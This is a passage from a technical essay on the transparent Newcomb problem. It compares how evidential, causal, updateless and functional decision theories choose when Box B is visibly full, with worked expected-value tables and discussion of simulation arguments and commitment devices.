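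Let *k* be the number of times more likely the agent is to see what looks like a full box when Box B is full than when it is empty. A look that tells it nothing has *k* = 1. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing what looks like a full box. If the agent one-boxes, the odds that Box B is full are 99 to 1 before taking account of the look, and the look multiplies them by *k*. If it two-boxes, the odds start at 1 to 99 instead. This gives:

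P(full | looks full, one-box) = 99*k* / (99*k* + 1)

P(full | looks full, two-box) = *k* / (*k* + 99)

For the evidential agent, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times the probability that the box is full given one-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times the probability that it is full given two-boxing, plus the sure $1,000. So the agent one-boxes when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. If the look favours a full box by *k* to 1, the gap is 9,800*k* / ((99*k* + 1)(*k* + 99)). For *k* of 1 or more, the gap stays above 0.001, and the agent leaves the $1,000, until *k* reaches about 98,900.

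| *k* | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **$990,000** | $11,000 |
| 99 | **$999,898** | $501,000 |
| 1,000 | **$999,990** | $910,918 |
| 10,000 | **$999,999** | $991,197 |
| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | **$1,000,011** |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | **$1,000,901** |

An agent needs to be very sure of what it sees before it takes both boxes, because the million dollars it could lose is a thousand times what it would gain. If it takes both after seeing what looks like a million dollars, either the predictor was wrong or the agent misperceived the box. At *k* = 99 these are equally likely. At *k* = 10,000 the agent would be about 99% sure that it had seen correctly, but the 1% chance of an empty box costs it nearly $10,000 in expectation, for a gain of $1,000. It takes both only when the chance of an empty box is below about 0.1%.

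A more accurate predictor raises the threshold for *k* further, to about 8,900 if the predictor is 90% accurate and about 998,000 if it is 99.9% accurate. The usual verdict that evidential agents take both boxes thus assumes that their sight is far more reliable than the predictor. That is reasonable for a person looking at stacks of banknotes in good light, but it might not hold for an agent who glances at the box through a dirty window.

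Evidential agents who inspect the box more carefully also do worse. Suppose that each look has *k* = 1,000. An agent that looks once leaves the thousand. If an agent looks twice, the two looks err independently, and it sees a full box both times, then *k* = 1,000,000 and it takes both boxes. A predictor who knows how each agent inspects the box will usually fill it for the one that looks once and leave it empty for the one that looks twice. The first agent averages about $990,000 and the second about $11,000.

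When a causal agent sees what looks like a full box, its probability that the box is full rises by the same amount whether it takes one box or both, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of *k*.

### When the agent might be the simulation

Drescher's predictor simulates the agent choosing after seeing a million dollars in the box. If the simulated agent is conscious and its experience is just like the real agent's, anyone who sees the million has to allow that they may be the simulated one.

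The idea was first applied to the original problem, for which Neal proposed it in 2006 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Scott Aaronson argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a predictor who can reliably foresee someone's choice must have a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of that person. If you are the copy, your decision affects the predictor's action through ordinary causation.

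With visible boxes, let *c* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Suppose first that the predictor always follows the simulation's choice, and that the real agent one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. If the agent is the simulation, its one-boxing gets the box filled, and the real agent leaves with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If the agent is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. A causal agent therefore one-boxes when

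*c* × $999,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which holds whenever *c* is above 0.1%. If the predictor follows the simulation only 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.102%.

For an evidential agent with the same fixed credence, the threshold is also 0.102%. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing is evidence that the real agent will get $990,010 on average, and two-boxing is evidence that the real agent will get $11,000 on average.

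An evidential agent's credence that it is the simulation should depend on its act, which makes one-boxing look better still. The simulated agent always sees a full box, but the real agent sees one only if the predictor fills it. In a hundred rounds with agents who two-box, a hundred simulated agents and about one real agent see the million. With agents who one-box, a hundred simulated agents and about 99 real ones see it. So an evidential agent who takes both boxes should be about 99% sure that it was the simulation and has cost its real counterpart the million. If it counts in this way, one-boxing is worth about $995,000 to it and two-boxing about $20,800.

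These agents condition on everything they see and don't use logical dependence. They one-box because seeing a full box doesn't tell them whether the real box has been filled yet.

#### Neal's argument of August 2026

Neal's new paper treats the idea in the most detail. It covers the original problem, in which Box B is opaque, the participants are human and the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal holds that a moderately accurate predictor could base its predictions on categories such as education and height, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. A predictor with 99.99% accuracy would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because someone's choice can depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks.

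Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. The simulation is then conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation. Neal gives the agent a probability of one half of being the simulation. For a causal agent, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. For an evidential agent, it is better by $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, or about $998,900. This is roughly twice as much because the evidential agent also treats its own one-boxing as evidence that its counterpart one-boxes.

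About visible boxes, Neal says only that supporters of both theories widely think it rational to take both, and that some versions of the problem are not entirely coherent. The argument extends to visible boxes only if the simulated agent sees what the real one sees. The full-box rule meets this condition. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor would need to simulate the agent only in front of an empty box. An agent who saw the million would then know that it was the real agent, and would take both boxes.

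The causal calculation is more complicated when the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers a predictor who runs three and predicts the choice that most of them make. If the other two are sure to one-box, a single simulated agent cannot change the outcome, so a causal agent would do better to two-box in case it is real. Neal finds that the stable solution is to choose at random, with a probability of about 0.99983 of one-boxing. This earns eight cents more than the million on average.

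#### Whether the simulation cares, and whether anyone is simulated

The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. A simulation that wants only money for itself gains nothing from either choice, because the predictor will probably switch it off soon after. The agent should then decide as if it were real, and in the transparent problem, under both theories, it should take both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail here.

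Neal thinks that indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and it never knows that it is not that participant. Neal also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute and yet care about their future selves. This seems persuasive for most people, but less so for the agents of decision theory, who can have any preferences, including a preference for money that they themselves will live to spend.

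A more serious objection is that the predictor need not simulate anyone conscious. Neal accepts that if detailed simulations had no experiences, a conscious participant would know it was not a simulation, and should treat the predictor like one who works from categories. For idealised agents, the predictor may not need a detailed simulation. It can predict a causal agent's choice in front of a full box by comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Neal's claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulated thoughts is plausible for people, whose minds wander, but not for an agent known to follow a simple rule.

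Because the threshold is so low, the objection has to leave almost no doubt. If the agent gives even a 1% chance to the simulation being conscious, and splits that chance equally between being the simulation and being real, its credence that it is the simulation is 0.5%, five times the threshold. The doubt remains even if the predictor is inaccurate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time in the original problem. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box on heads. The agent should assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, depending on how it divides its credence among the possible copies of itself.

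Cooper and colleagues also suggest an answer to the objection. What matters may be whether something behaves as the agent does. If so, the agent should allow that it might be the prediction, even if the predictor simulates nobody. This would extend the argument to every accurate predictor, but the agent would have to take seriously that it might be a step in a calculation. An agent who finds that absurd is left with the ordinary causal verdict, which is to take both boxes.

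### What the agent would pay beforehand

Evidential and causal agents who expect to face the transparent problem can foresee that they will average only $11,000 if they make no commitment. Suppose such an agent can bind itself, before the predictor examines it, to leave the $1,000 if it sees that Box B is full, while staying free to take the $1,000 if Box B is empty. MacDermott and colleagues note that both kinds of agent would accept, because the commitment raises their expected winnings to $990,010. They would pay up to $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010 for it.

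The agent could also bind itself without physical restraint, by depositing $1,001 with a friend who returns it unless the agent takes both boxes after seeing the million. In front of a full box, one-boxing would then leave the agent $1,000,000 better off and two-boxing $999,999, so evidential and causal decision theory would both tell it to leave the thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows the agent can't see Box B and forecasts its blindfolded choice, the agent faces the original Newcomb problem. It then one-boxes and averages $990,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000. The commitment is worth $10 more because it lets the agent take the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. A causal agent would pay nothing for a blindfold, since it would take both boxes either way.

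Yudkowsky and Soares treat this willingness to pay for ignorance as an argument against EDT. An evidential agent that chose its whole policy using the beliefs it held before seeing the boxes would need neither device.

The price of binding also depends on the agent using its own plans as evidence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of extending EDT to a series of choices. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also counts the acts it plans to perform later. Suppose an agent plans to two-box if it stays free, but its model of itself gives only a 50% chance that it would take both boxes after seeing that Box B is full. If it is action-evidential, it thinks that declining the commitment leaves a 50% chance of a full box. It then expects 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so it would pay at most $489,010 to commit. If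 it is policy-evidential, it treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that Box B will be empty, and would pay up to the full $979,010.

The offer of a commitment appeals to both kinds of agent only if it comes before the prediction and before the observation. The causal agent needs it before the prediction because, once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, a commitment cannot affect the contents, and it costs the agent $1,000 if the box turns out to be full. If the agent gives that a 1% chance, it would pay up to $10 to avoid the commitment. Strictly, the offer has to come before whatever the predictor uses as evidence. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor works from DNA taken at birth, so a causal agent sees no benefit in binding itself at any point after birth.

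An evidential agent can still want the commitment after the prediction, as long as it has not looked. If the predictor also foresaw how the agent would respond to the offer, accepting is evidence that the box is full, and the agent would again pay up to $979,010. But if the predictor did not foresee the offer, it predicted what the agent would do when free to take both boxes. If the agent already knows what it would have done, accepting gives it no new evidence about the contents. Only an offer made before the prediction avoids this difficulty.

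Neither a blindfold nor a commitment can help once the agent has looked. A blindfold cannot erase what the agent already knows, and a commitment to leave the thousand if the box is full is irrelevant if the box is empty. If the agent has already made that commitment and then sees the million, it would pay up to $1,000 to be released from the commitment.

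## Choosing a policy without updating on what is seen

As before, the predictor follows the full-box rule and is right 99% of the time. An agent that makes a binding commitment before the prediction averages $990,010. An updateless agent averages the same without one, because even after seeing the million, it chooses by the calculation that made the commitment attractive.

### Scoring the policies

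The agent goes through four steps:

1. It keeps the probabilities it had before looking. Here these are a 99% chance that the predictor follows its rule and a 1% chance that it does the opposite.
2. For each policy, it uses those probabilities to work out how likely each observation is and what the policy would then earn.
3. It picks the policy with the highest average.
4. It looks at the box and does what that policy prescribes for what it sees.

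The best policy is to one-box if Box B is full and two-box if it is empty, which averages $990,010. Always two-boxing averages $11,000. The agent does not recalculate these averages after seeing the million, so it takes only Box B.

The $979,010 gap between the two policies has two components. Two-boxing on a full box earns an extra $1,000, but a two-boxer sees a full box only in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, so the extra is worth $10 on average. Being a two-boxer also lowers the chance of a full box from 99% to 1%. Leaving aside the extra $1,000, a full box yields $999,000 more than an empty one, so the lower chance costs 0.98 × $999,000 = $979,020. An updateful agent that sees the million ignores this loss, because it already knows the box is full, and counts the extra $1,000 at its full value.

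### Earlier versions of the idea

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, held that the rational way to deliberate is the one that makes one's life go best, which may mean carrying out an earlier intention even when another act would now be better for one. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier limited this by holding that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Leaving the thousand beside a full box passes this test, because an agent who had not intended to leave it would probably have found the box empty.

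Meacham proposed that an agent should use its initial beliefs to evaluate complete strategies, then perform the act the best strategy prescribes. An agent following the evidential version of this rule one-boxes even when it can see what is in the boxes, which Meacham counts among the version's counterintuitive consequences.

The name "updateless" comes from a separate line of work. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) imagines an AI that knows its own source code and has to choose an output for the input it has received. Without ever explicitly updating its probabilities, the AI works out what would happen in every program it cares about if its code returned one output on that input instead of another. Dai posted the proposal on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and it became known as updateless decision theory only later.

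Dai's first version chooses an output only for the input received. McAllister (2011) describes a revised version, which scores every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives and then looks up the answer, as in the four steps above. Both versions leave the thousand under the full-box rule, but they can differ under the whatever-is-seen rule, which gives the million only to agents who would one-box whether they saw a full box or an empty one. Suppose an agent is certain that it would two-box on an empty box. If it sees a full box and chooses only its response to that, one-boxing is worth $10,990 and two-boxing $11,000, because its response to an empty box already fails the predictor's test. If it is also certain that it would two-box on a full box, it two-boxes on an empty one for a similar reason. Both beliefs are then true, and the agent averages $11,000. An agent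 that scores whole policies finds that always one-boxing is worth $990,000.

### When updating makes a difference

An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and it tries to maximize its average score.

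Suppose the first ball is red. Four of the remaining nine balls are red, so an agent that updates will say 4/9. An updateless agent looks for the best policy across all the orders in which the balls might come out. Its answer after a red first ball, *r*, matters only in the half of cases that begin with red, so it contributes this much to the average score for the second draw:

½ × [4/9 × log *r* + 5/9 × log(1 − *r*)]

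This is highest when *r* = 4/9. The factor of ½ does not change which answer is best, and the cases that begin with a white ball add the same amount whatever *r* is. The updateless agent therefore gives the same answer as the agent that updates.

Updating removes the cases that an observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This does no harm if the agent's response to the observation has no bearing on how likely the observation was or on what happens in the other cases. For example, the agent's answer about the second ball has no bearing on the first. In the transparent Newcomb problem, though, the predictor tried to foresee the agent's response to a full box, so that response has a large bearing on whether the agent sees a full box.

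The same reasoning helps answer how early the "initial" beliefs in Meacham's rule should be. Meacham suggests that they could be the beliefs an agent should have with no evidence. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, objects that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should use them. In this problem, the choice of starting point need not matter. If the agent initially believed it had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the predictor, the advantage of the reciprocating policy would shrink from $979,010 to about 98 cents, but that policy would still be the best. This assumes that the agent's response to a full box affects nothing outside the problem.

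### Fiona's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent problem for an agent called Fiona, who follows FDT. Her model has one node for what her decision procedure outputs when she sees a full box and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one. When she sees the million, she intervenes on the full-box node instead of conditioning on what she sees.

Fiona first sets the full-box node to one-boxing. If the predictor is right, Box B is full and she leaves with $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, the box is empty, and the empty-box node controls what she does. Let *q* be her probability of two-boxing in that case. The average is

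0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10

She then sets the full-box node to two-boxing. If the predictor is right, she now finds the box empty and gets *q* × $1,000 on average, and if the predictor is wrong, she gets $1,001,000:

0.99 × *q* × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

Fiona's best response to an empty box is to take both boxes, so *q* should be 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000, as she would for any other value of *q*.

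This calculation is odd because Fiona can see a million dollars, yet when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty one. She does this because her current reasoning is the procedure she runs when she sees a full box, and the predictor has forecast that procedure's output, whether or not she ever gets to act on it. If that output were to take both boxes, she would probably never have run the procedure in front of a real full box.

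The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this step does not match their arithmetic. According to the formula, Fiona maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = *a*), Obs = full]

Both averages above include cases where Box B is empty, but conditioning on Obs = full gives those cases probability zero. Taken literally, the formula leads to two-boxing. If the output is one-boxing, only the cases where the predictor was right remain, and they are worth $1,000,000. If the output is two-boxing, only the cases where the predictor was wrong remain. Conditioning raises their probability from 1% to 100%, and they are worth $1,001,000.

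The extra condition is probably a slip. The general formula for FDT does not contain it, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain in words that Fiona does not condition on what she sees. But the slip is informative, because the prediction depends logically on Fiona's output in both calculations. Only the conditioning differs, and it reverses the verdict. (The literal formula amounts to what MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT.)

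### The same choice with ordinary causation

Fiona is updateless and also uses logical dependence, so her calculation cannot show whether an updateless agent needs logical dependence to leave the thousand. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two features by classifying decision theories in two ways. A theory may be evidential, causal or functional, and each kind can be updateful or updateless. The updateless versions drop the observation and choose a policy π instead of an act:

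Updateless EDT: choose the π that maximises E[V | Policy = π]

Updateless CDT: choose the π that maximises E[V | do(Policy = π)]

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as having the same formula as updateless CDT, but with logical dependence in the model.

An updateless evidential agent reasons that someone with the reciprocating policy has a 99% chance of finding the million, while someone who always two-boxes has a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $990,010 and $11,000, so the agent leaves the thousand when it finds the million. To condition on each policy, the agent only needs to give it a probability above zero.

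An updateless causal agent gets the same two figures. Its act still has no effect on Box B, but it now intervenes on its policy, which the predictor examined before filling the box. An ordinary causal model therefore has an arrow from the policy to the prediction. Setting the policy to "one-box if full, two-box if empty" makes the predictor 99% likely to fill the box. The agent imagines only that it had a different disposition and that the predictor found this out by ordinary causal means. Unlike Fiona, it does not have to imagine that a mathematical fact is different.

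Because the physical and logical models agree here, MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's one-boxing to updatelessness, "rather than FDT's alternative notion of causality". They give these verdicts for all six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
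| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | **one-box** | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | **one-box** | defect |
| FDT | one-box | **one-box** | cooperate |

Neither CDT nor updateless CDT uses logical dependence, but updateless CDT leaves the thousand. Updatelessness is therefore enough to make an agent one-box when it sees a full box, even without logical dependence, provided that the agent's policy influences the prediction. It may not be necessary, since an agent might find some other way to one-box while accepting that the box is full.

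The last column is a problem where logical dependence does matter. Two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An updateless causal agent reasons that changing its policy would not physically change its twin's, so it defects, which gets it $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An FDT agent treats the two policies as outputs of one computation, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and cooperates. Being updateless makes no difference here, because neither agent observes anything before choosing.

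#### When the policy comes too late

Updateless CDT one-boxes only if the agent's policy is one of the physical causes of the prediction. The 2009 blog post *Decision theory* describes an early version, in which an agent intervenes on its own "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. This agent one-boxes in the original Newcomb problem because the predictor has scanned its brain. Barnett develops a similar theory, policy-based causal decision theory. Its agent uses the same graph for Newcomb's problem as an ordinary causal agent, but intervenes on the policy node instead of the act node.

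According to Barnett, a policy comes into existence with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, and the policy node stands for that thing. For an AI, this is its original source code. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world long before the agent existed would also determine the agent's policy, but Barnett does not count that state as the policy because it does not implement anything.

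An updateless causal agent therefore cannot influence a prediction made before its policy exists. Meacham describes a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice before the agent is born. Suppose that, before looking, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to such a predictor having filled Box B. Intervening on the policy does not change this probability. The reciprocating policy is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, and always two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so the updateless causal agent now takes both boxes.

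If the early predictor is still 99% accurate, an updateless evidential agent one-boxes, because its policy is strong evidence of what the predictor did. An FDT agent also one-boxes if the predictor made the forecast by working out what the agent's procedure would output. So an updateless agent one-boxes only if it also regards the prediction as dependent on its policy, whether causally, evidentially or logically.

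#### Finding out what a policy is worth

The three updateless theories also need different kinds of information. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless evidential agent needs only a record of how similar agents with each policy have fared. An updateless causal agent needs results from an experiment that randomly assigns policies to agents before the predictor examines them. For FDT, nobody knows even in principle what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a computation's output everywhere at once.

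MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. In their view, the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But even the record that updateless EDT needs is hard to compile. A single choice does not reveal an agent's whole policy, so someone would have to inspect the agents or test them repeatedly.

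### Choosing a policy while still conditioning

Updateless theories differ from the usual ones in that they choose a policy and do not condition on the observation. Choosing a policy is not enough on its own, even though the prediction depends on the policy. Suppose a causal agent intervenes on its policy and then conditions on having seen a full box. Setting the policy to always two-boxing makes a full box unlikely, but conditioning makes it certain again. The agent then compares what each policy earns from a full box, which is the same comparison it would make between acts.

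The table gives a causal agent's figures for all four combinations. The figures in the third row are for an agent that gave a full box a probability of 0.5 before looking.

| The agent chooses | Conditions on a full box? | One-boxing on full | Two-boxing on full |
|---|---|---|---|
| an act | yes | $1,000,000 | **$1,001,000** |
| a policy | yes | $1,000,000 | **$1,001,000** |
| an act | no | $500,000 | **$501,000** |
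| a policy | no | **$990,010** | $11,000 |

MacDermott and colleagues find it hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would do better by choosing a policy than by choosing an act. They therefore prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

Dropping the observation is also not enough for a causal agent, as the third row shows, because its act does not influence the prediction. An evidential agent that drops the observation but still chooses between acts does better. Suppose that, before looking, it thinks it is equally likely to have the reciprocating policy or to always two-box. Given those two possibilities, agents who one-box always get $1,000,000, while agents who two-box average about $10,900, so it one-boxes. Because it ignores what it sees, it also one-boxes when the box is empty, and gets nothing. It averages $990,000,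 which is $10 less than if it had chosen a policy.

An agent could also update without losing the value of the cases it rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such a learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their expected payoff to a running total instead of discarding it. They tested the agent on a version of the original Newcomb problem, where it one-boxed if the predictor was accurate enough, but the rule is easy to apply to visible boxes. After the agent sees a full box, the reciprocating policy has $990,000 from the cases that remain and $10 carried over from the empty-box cases. Always two-boxing has $10,010 from the cases that remain and $990 carried over. The totals are again $990,010 and $11,000, so the agent would take only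 the full box.

The rule then rescales the results, and for this problem it would have to rescale all policies in the same way. If the agent rescaled each policy's figures separately, it would subtract the amount carried over and divide the remainder by that policy's own chance of a full box. The reciprocating policy would then score $990,000 / 0.99 = $1,000,000 and always two-boxing would score $10,010 / 0.01 = $1,001,000, so the agent would take both boxes.

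## A visibly full box: logical dependence combined with updating

Updateless CDT leaves the thousand behind without using logical dependence. Writers disagree about what an agent does if it instead uses logical dependence but updates on what it sees. Yudkowsky says it takes only the full box, while MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it takes both boxes. The predictor below still follows the full-box rule with 99% accuracy.

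### Two theories that update and disagree

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) preceded FDT and, like FDT, treats an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation (*Timeless Decision Theory*, 2010). According to his earlier post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a timeless agent conditions on the initial state of its own computation and then supposes that the computation had some particular output. It then works out what the things that depend on that output would have been, even those it already knows about.

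Yudkowsky applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already safe in town when the time comes to pay. The agent remembers the ride, but it calculates that the driver would have left it in the desert if it had decided not to pay, so it pays. A full Box B is also a known consequence of the agent's output, so by the same reasoning the agent leaves the thousand.

MacDermott and colleagues define updateful FDT, which they believe nobody had described before, although it bears some similarity to a theory of Spohn's. Its formula looks just like CDT's:

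Updateful FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

The model now includes logical dependence, so setting the act also changes the prediction. The agent therefore one-boxes in the original Newcomb problem. But when it sees that the box is full, it conditions on Obs = full, which keeps the million in place whichever act it considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

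Both agents use the observation and treat the prediction as dependent on their choice. They disagree because they update and intervene in different orders.

### Intervening first and updating first

Suppose someone bets $10 on heads and loses. Would they have won if they had bet on tails? Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps:

1. Infer: use what happened to update beliefs about the background facts. The bet on heads lost, so the coin landed tails.
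2. Intervene: set the bet to tails and leave the coin alone.
3. Predict: work out what follows. The bet on tails wins.

A background fact is one that nothing else in the model determines, such as how the coin lands. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes and some background facts. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the intervention as deleting the equation for the chosen variable, so that its new value carries no information about its former causes.

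Reversing the first two steps gives the strange answer that the bettor was going to lose either way. If we set the bet to tails and then condition on the bettor having lost, the coin must have landed heads. The mistake is holding the loss fixed even though it depends on the bet, which changes the coin's result instead.

The order of updating and intervening matters to an agent that intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, because the predictor filled the box according to that output. It doesn't matter to a causal agent, because what that agent sees doesn't depend on its physical act.

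The model that Yudkowsky and Soares use for Fiona makes the difference easy to calculate. It has a separate variable for whether the predictor is accurate, with a 99% chance that it is. Together with the procedure's output on a full box, this determines what is in Box B. If the agent takes both boxes whenever Box B is empty, the possible results are:

| | Output on a full box: one-box | Output on a full box: two-box |
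|---|---|---|
| Predictor accurate | box full, $1,000,000 | box empty, $1,000 |
| Predictor inaccurate | box empty, $1,000 | box full, $1,001,000 |

An agent that intervenes first, as in updateful FDT, picks a column and then discards the cell in which the box is empty. Only the two full-box payoffs are left, so it takes both boxes. The agent's belief about the predictor also depends on the column, since it considers the predictor accurate if it one-boxes and inaccurate if it two-boxes.

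An agent that updates first uses the full box to work out how likely the predictor is to have been accurate. Call this probability *A*. The agent then keeps *A* the same for both options and lets the contents of the box change:

One-boxing: *A* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *A*) × $1,000

Two-boxing: *A* × $1,000 + (1 − *A*) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is worth more when *A* is above about 0.50025, so an agent that updates first will leave the thousand if it thinks the predictor was even slightly more likely than not to have been accurate.

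This agent does not fit the classification of MacDermott and colleagues. They describe three kinds of models, taken from Pearl: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Their formulas for the six theories need only the first two, but updating before intervening requires a counterfactual model, which includes the background facts.

Their method for building an updateful FDT would also be hard to use if the agent updates before it intervenes. They suggest reversing the arrow in FDT's graph from the decision rule to the decision, so that choosing an act changes the rule. In the transparent problem this creates a loop, because the decision now affects the rule, the rule affects the prediction, and the agent sees the prediction before deciding. Intervening on the decision breaks the loop by cutting the arrow from the prediction to the decision. An agent that updates first would have to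 reason with the loop still in place.

### What the agent expects of itself

The probability *A* depends on what the agent expected to do. Let *r* be its self-belief in one-boxing, meaning the probability it gave, before looking, to one-boxing on a full box. It could see a full box because the predictor was accurate and its output is to one-box, which had probability 0.99 × *r*. Or the predictor was inaccurate and its output is to two-box, which had probability 0.01 × (1 − *r*). Therefore:

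*A* = 0.99*r* / (0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*))

| Self-belief *r* | *A* | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9999 | **$999,898** | $1,102 |
| 50% | 0.99 | **$990,010** | $11,000 |
| 10% | 0.917 | **$916,750** | $84,333 |
| 2% | 0.669 | **$669,250** | $332,081 |
| 1% | 0.5 | $500,500 | **$501,000** |
| 0.1% | 0.090 | $91,074 | **$910,836** |

The verdict changes when the agent gives itself about a 1.001% chance of one-boxing. Above that threshold, the agent treats the full box as evidence that the predictor was right about it, and leaves the thousand. An agent that was nearly certain it would two-box treats the full box as evidence of an error. It then reasons that one-boxing would have gone with an empty box, and takes both boxes. The threshold is roughly the predictor's error rate, so it is about 10% for a predictor that is 90% accurate.

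Both expectations are self-confirming. Agents who expect to one-box do so, and because the predictor can foresee this, they average $990,010. Agents who are nearly certain they will two-box do so as well, and they average $11,000. When one of them finds a full box, it correctly concludes that the predictor has made a mistake.

Evidential agents' expectations about their own choices can also be self-fulfilling, but these agents one-box after seeing a full box only if they are completely certain that they will. An agent that updates first and uses logical dependence one-boxes unless it is almost certain that it won't.

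Since the agent can work out which option its theory favours, it might use that as evidence about what it will do. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes Joyce's version of this for causal agents. The agent evaluates its options, becomes more confident that it will take the better one, and repeats this with its new beliefs until they stop changing. In the paper's main example, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. You are in Damascus, getting to Aleppo costs $1, and you value your life at $1,000. The more you expect to stay, the better leaving looks, and vice versa. You end up 50.05% confident that you will stay.

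With a full box, the same process makes one-boxing look better the more the agent expects to do it, so a self-belief above the threshold rises towards certainty and one below it falls towards zero. An agent that starts with no idea what it will do ends up one-boxing. But someone who knows they have followed CDT for years could adopt the new theory with a self-belief below 1% and never come to one-box. Fiona avoids this because she compares $990,010 with $11,000 whatever she expects to do.

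### How the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares use a single variable for accuracy, so a predictor that errs would have erred whichever choice the agent's procedure produced. A crossed wire that swaps "one-box" and "two-box" would have this effect, but most errors probably wouldn't. A predictor that mistook a two-boxer for a one-boxer would probably have been right if the agent had been a one-boxer.

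Two other predictors are also 99% accurate about every agent. The first has an independent 1% chance of error for each output the agent's procedure might have. The second reads the agent correctly 98% of the time, but has a 1% chance of filling the box regardless of the agent and a 1% chance of leaving it empty regardless of the agent.

With independent errors, let *w* be the probability, given the full box, that the agent's actual output is to one-box. It equals the *A* calculated above. If the output is to one-box, the full box shows that the predictor reads that output correctly, but gives no information about how it would have read the other. If the output is to two-box, the full box shows that the predictor misreads that output, but one-boxing would still have gone with a full box 99% of the time. This gives:

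One-boxing: $990,010 + *w* × $9,990

Two-boxing: $1,001,000 − *w* × $990,000

The agent leaves the $1,000 when *w* is above about 0.011, which corresponds to a self-belief of only about 0.011%. The threshold is even lower with the predictor that gets stuck. A full box then means that the predictor either correctly identified a one-boxer or was stuck on "fill", and in both cases the box would be full if the agent one-boxed. One-boxing is therefore worth a certain $1,000,000, and the agent takes both boxes only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor was stuck.

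The table compares the three predictors for an agent that thought it had only a 0.1% chance of one-boxing.

| How errors arise | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | Agent one-boxes if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault reverses either prediction | $91,074 | **$910,836** | 1.0% |
| Independent error for each output | **$990,911** | $911,738 | 0.011% |
| Predictor sometimes stuck | **$1,000,000** | $911,747 | 0.001% |

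As long as the predictor has a 1% chance of error for each output, the threshold lies between the values in the first and last rows, however the errors are linked. How one models the errors therefore matters only for agents who were at least 99% sure that they would take both boxes.

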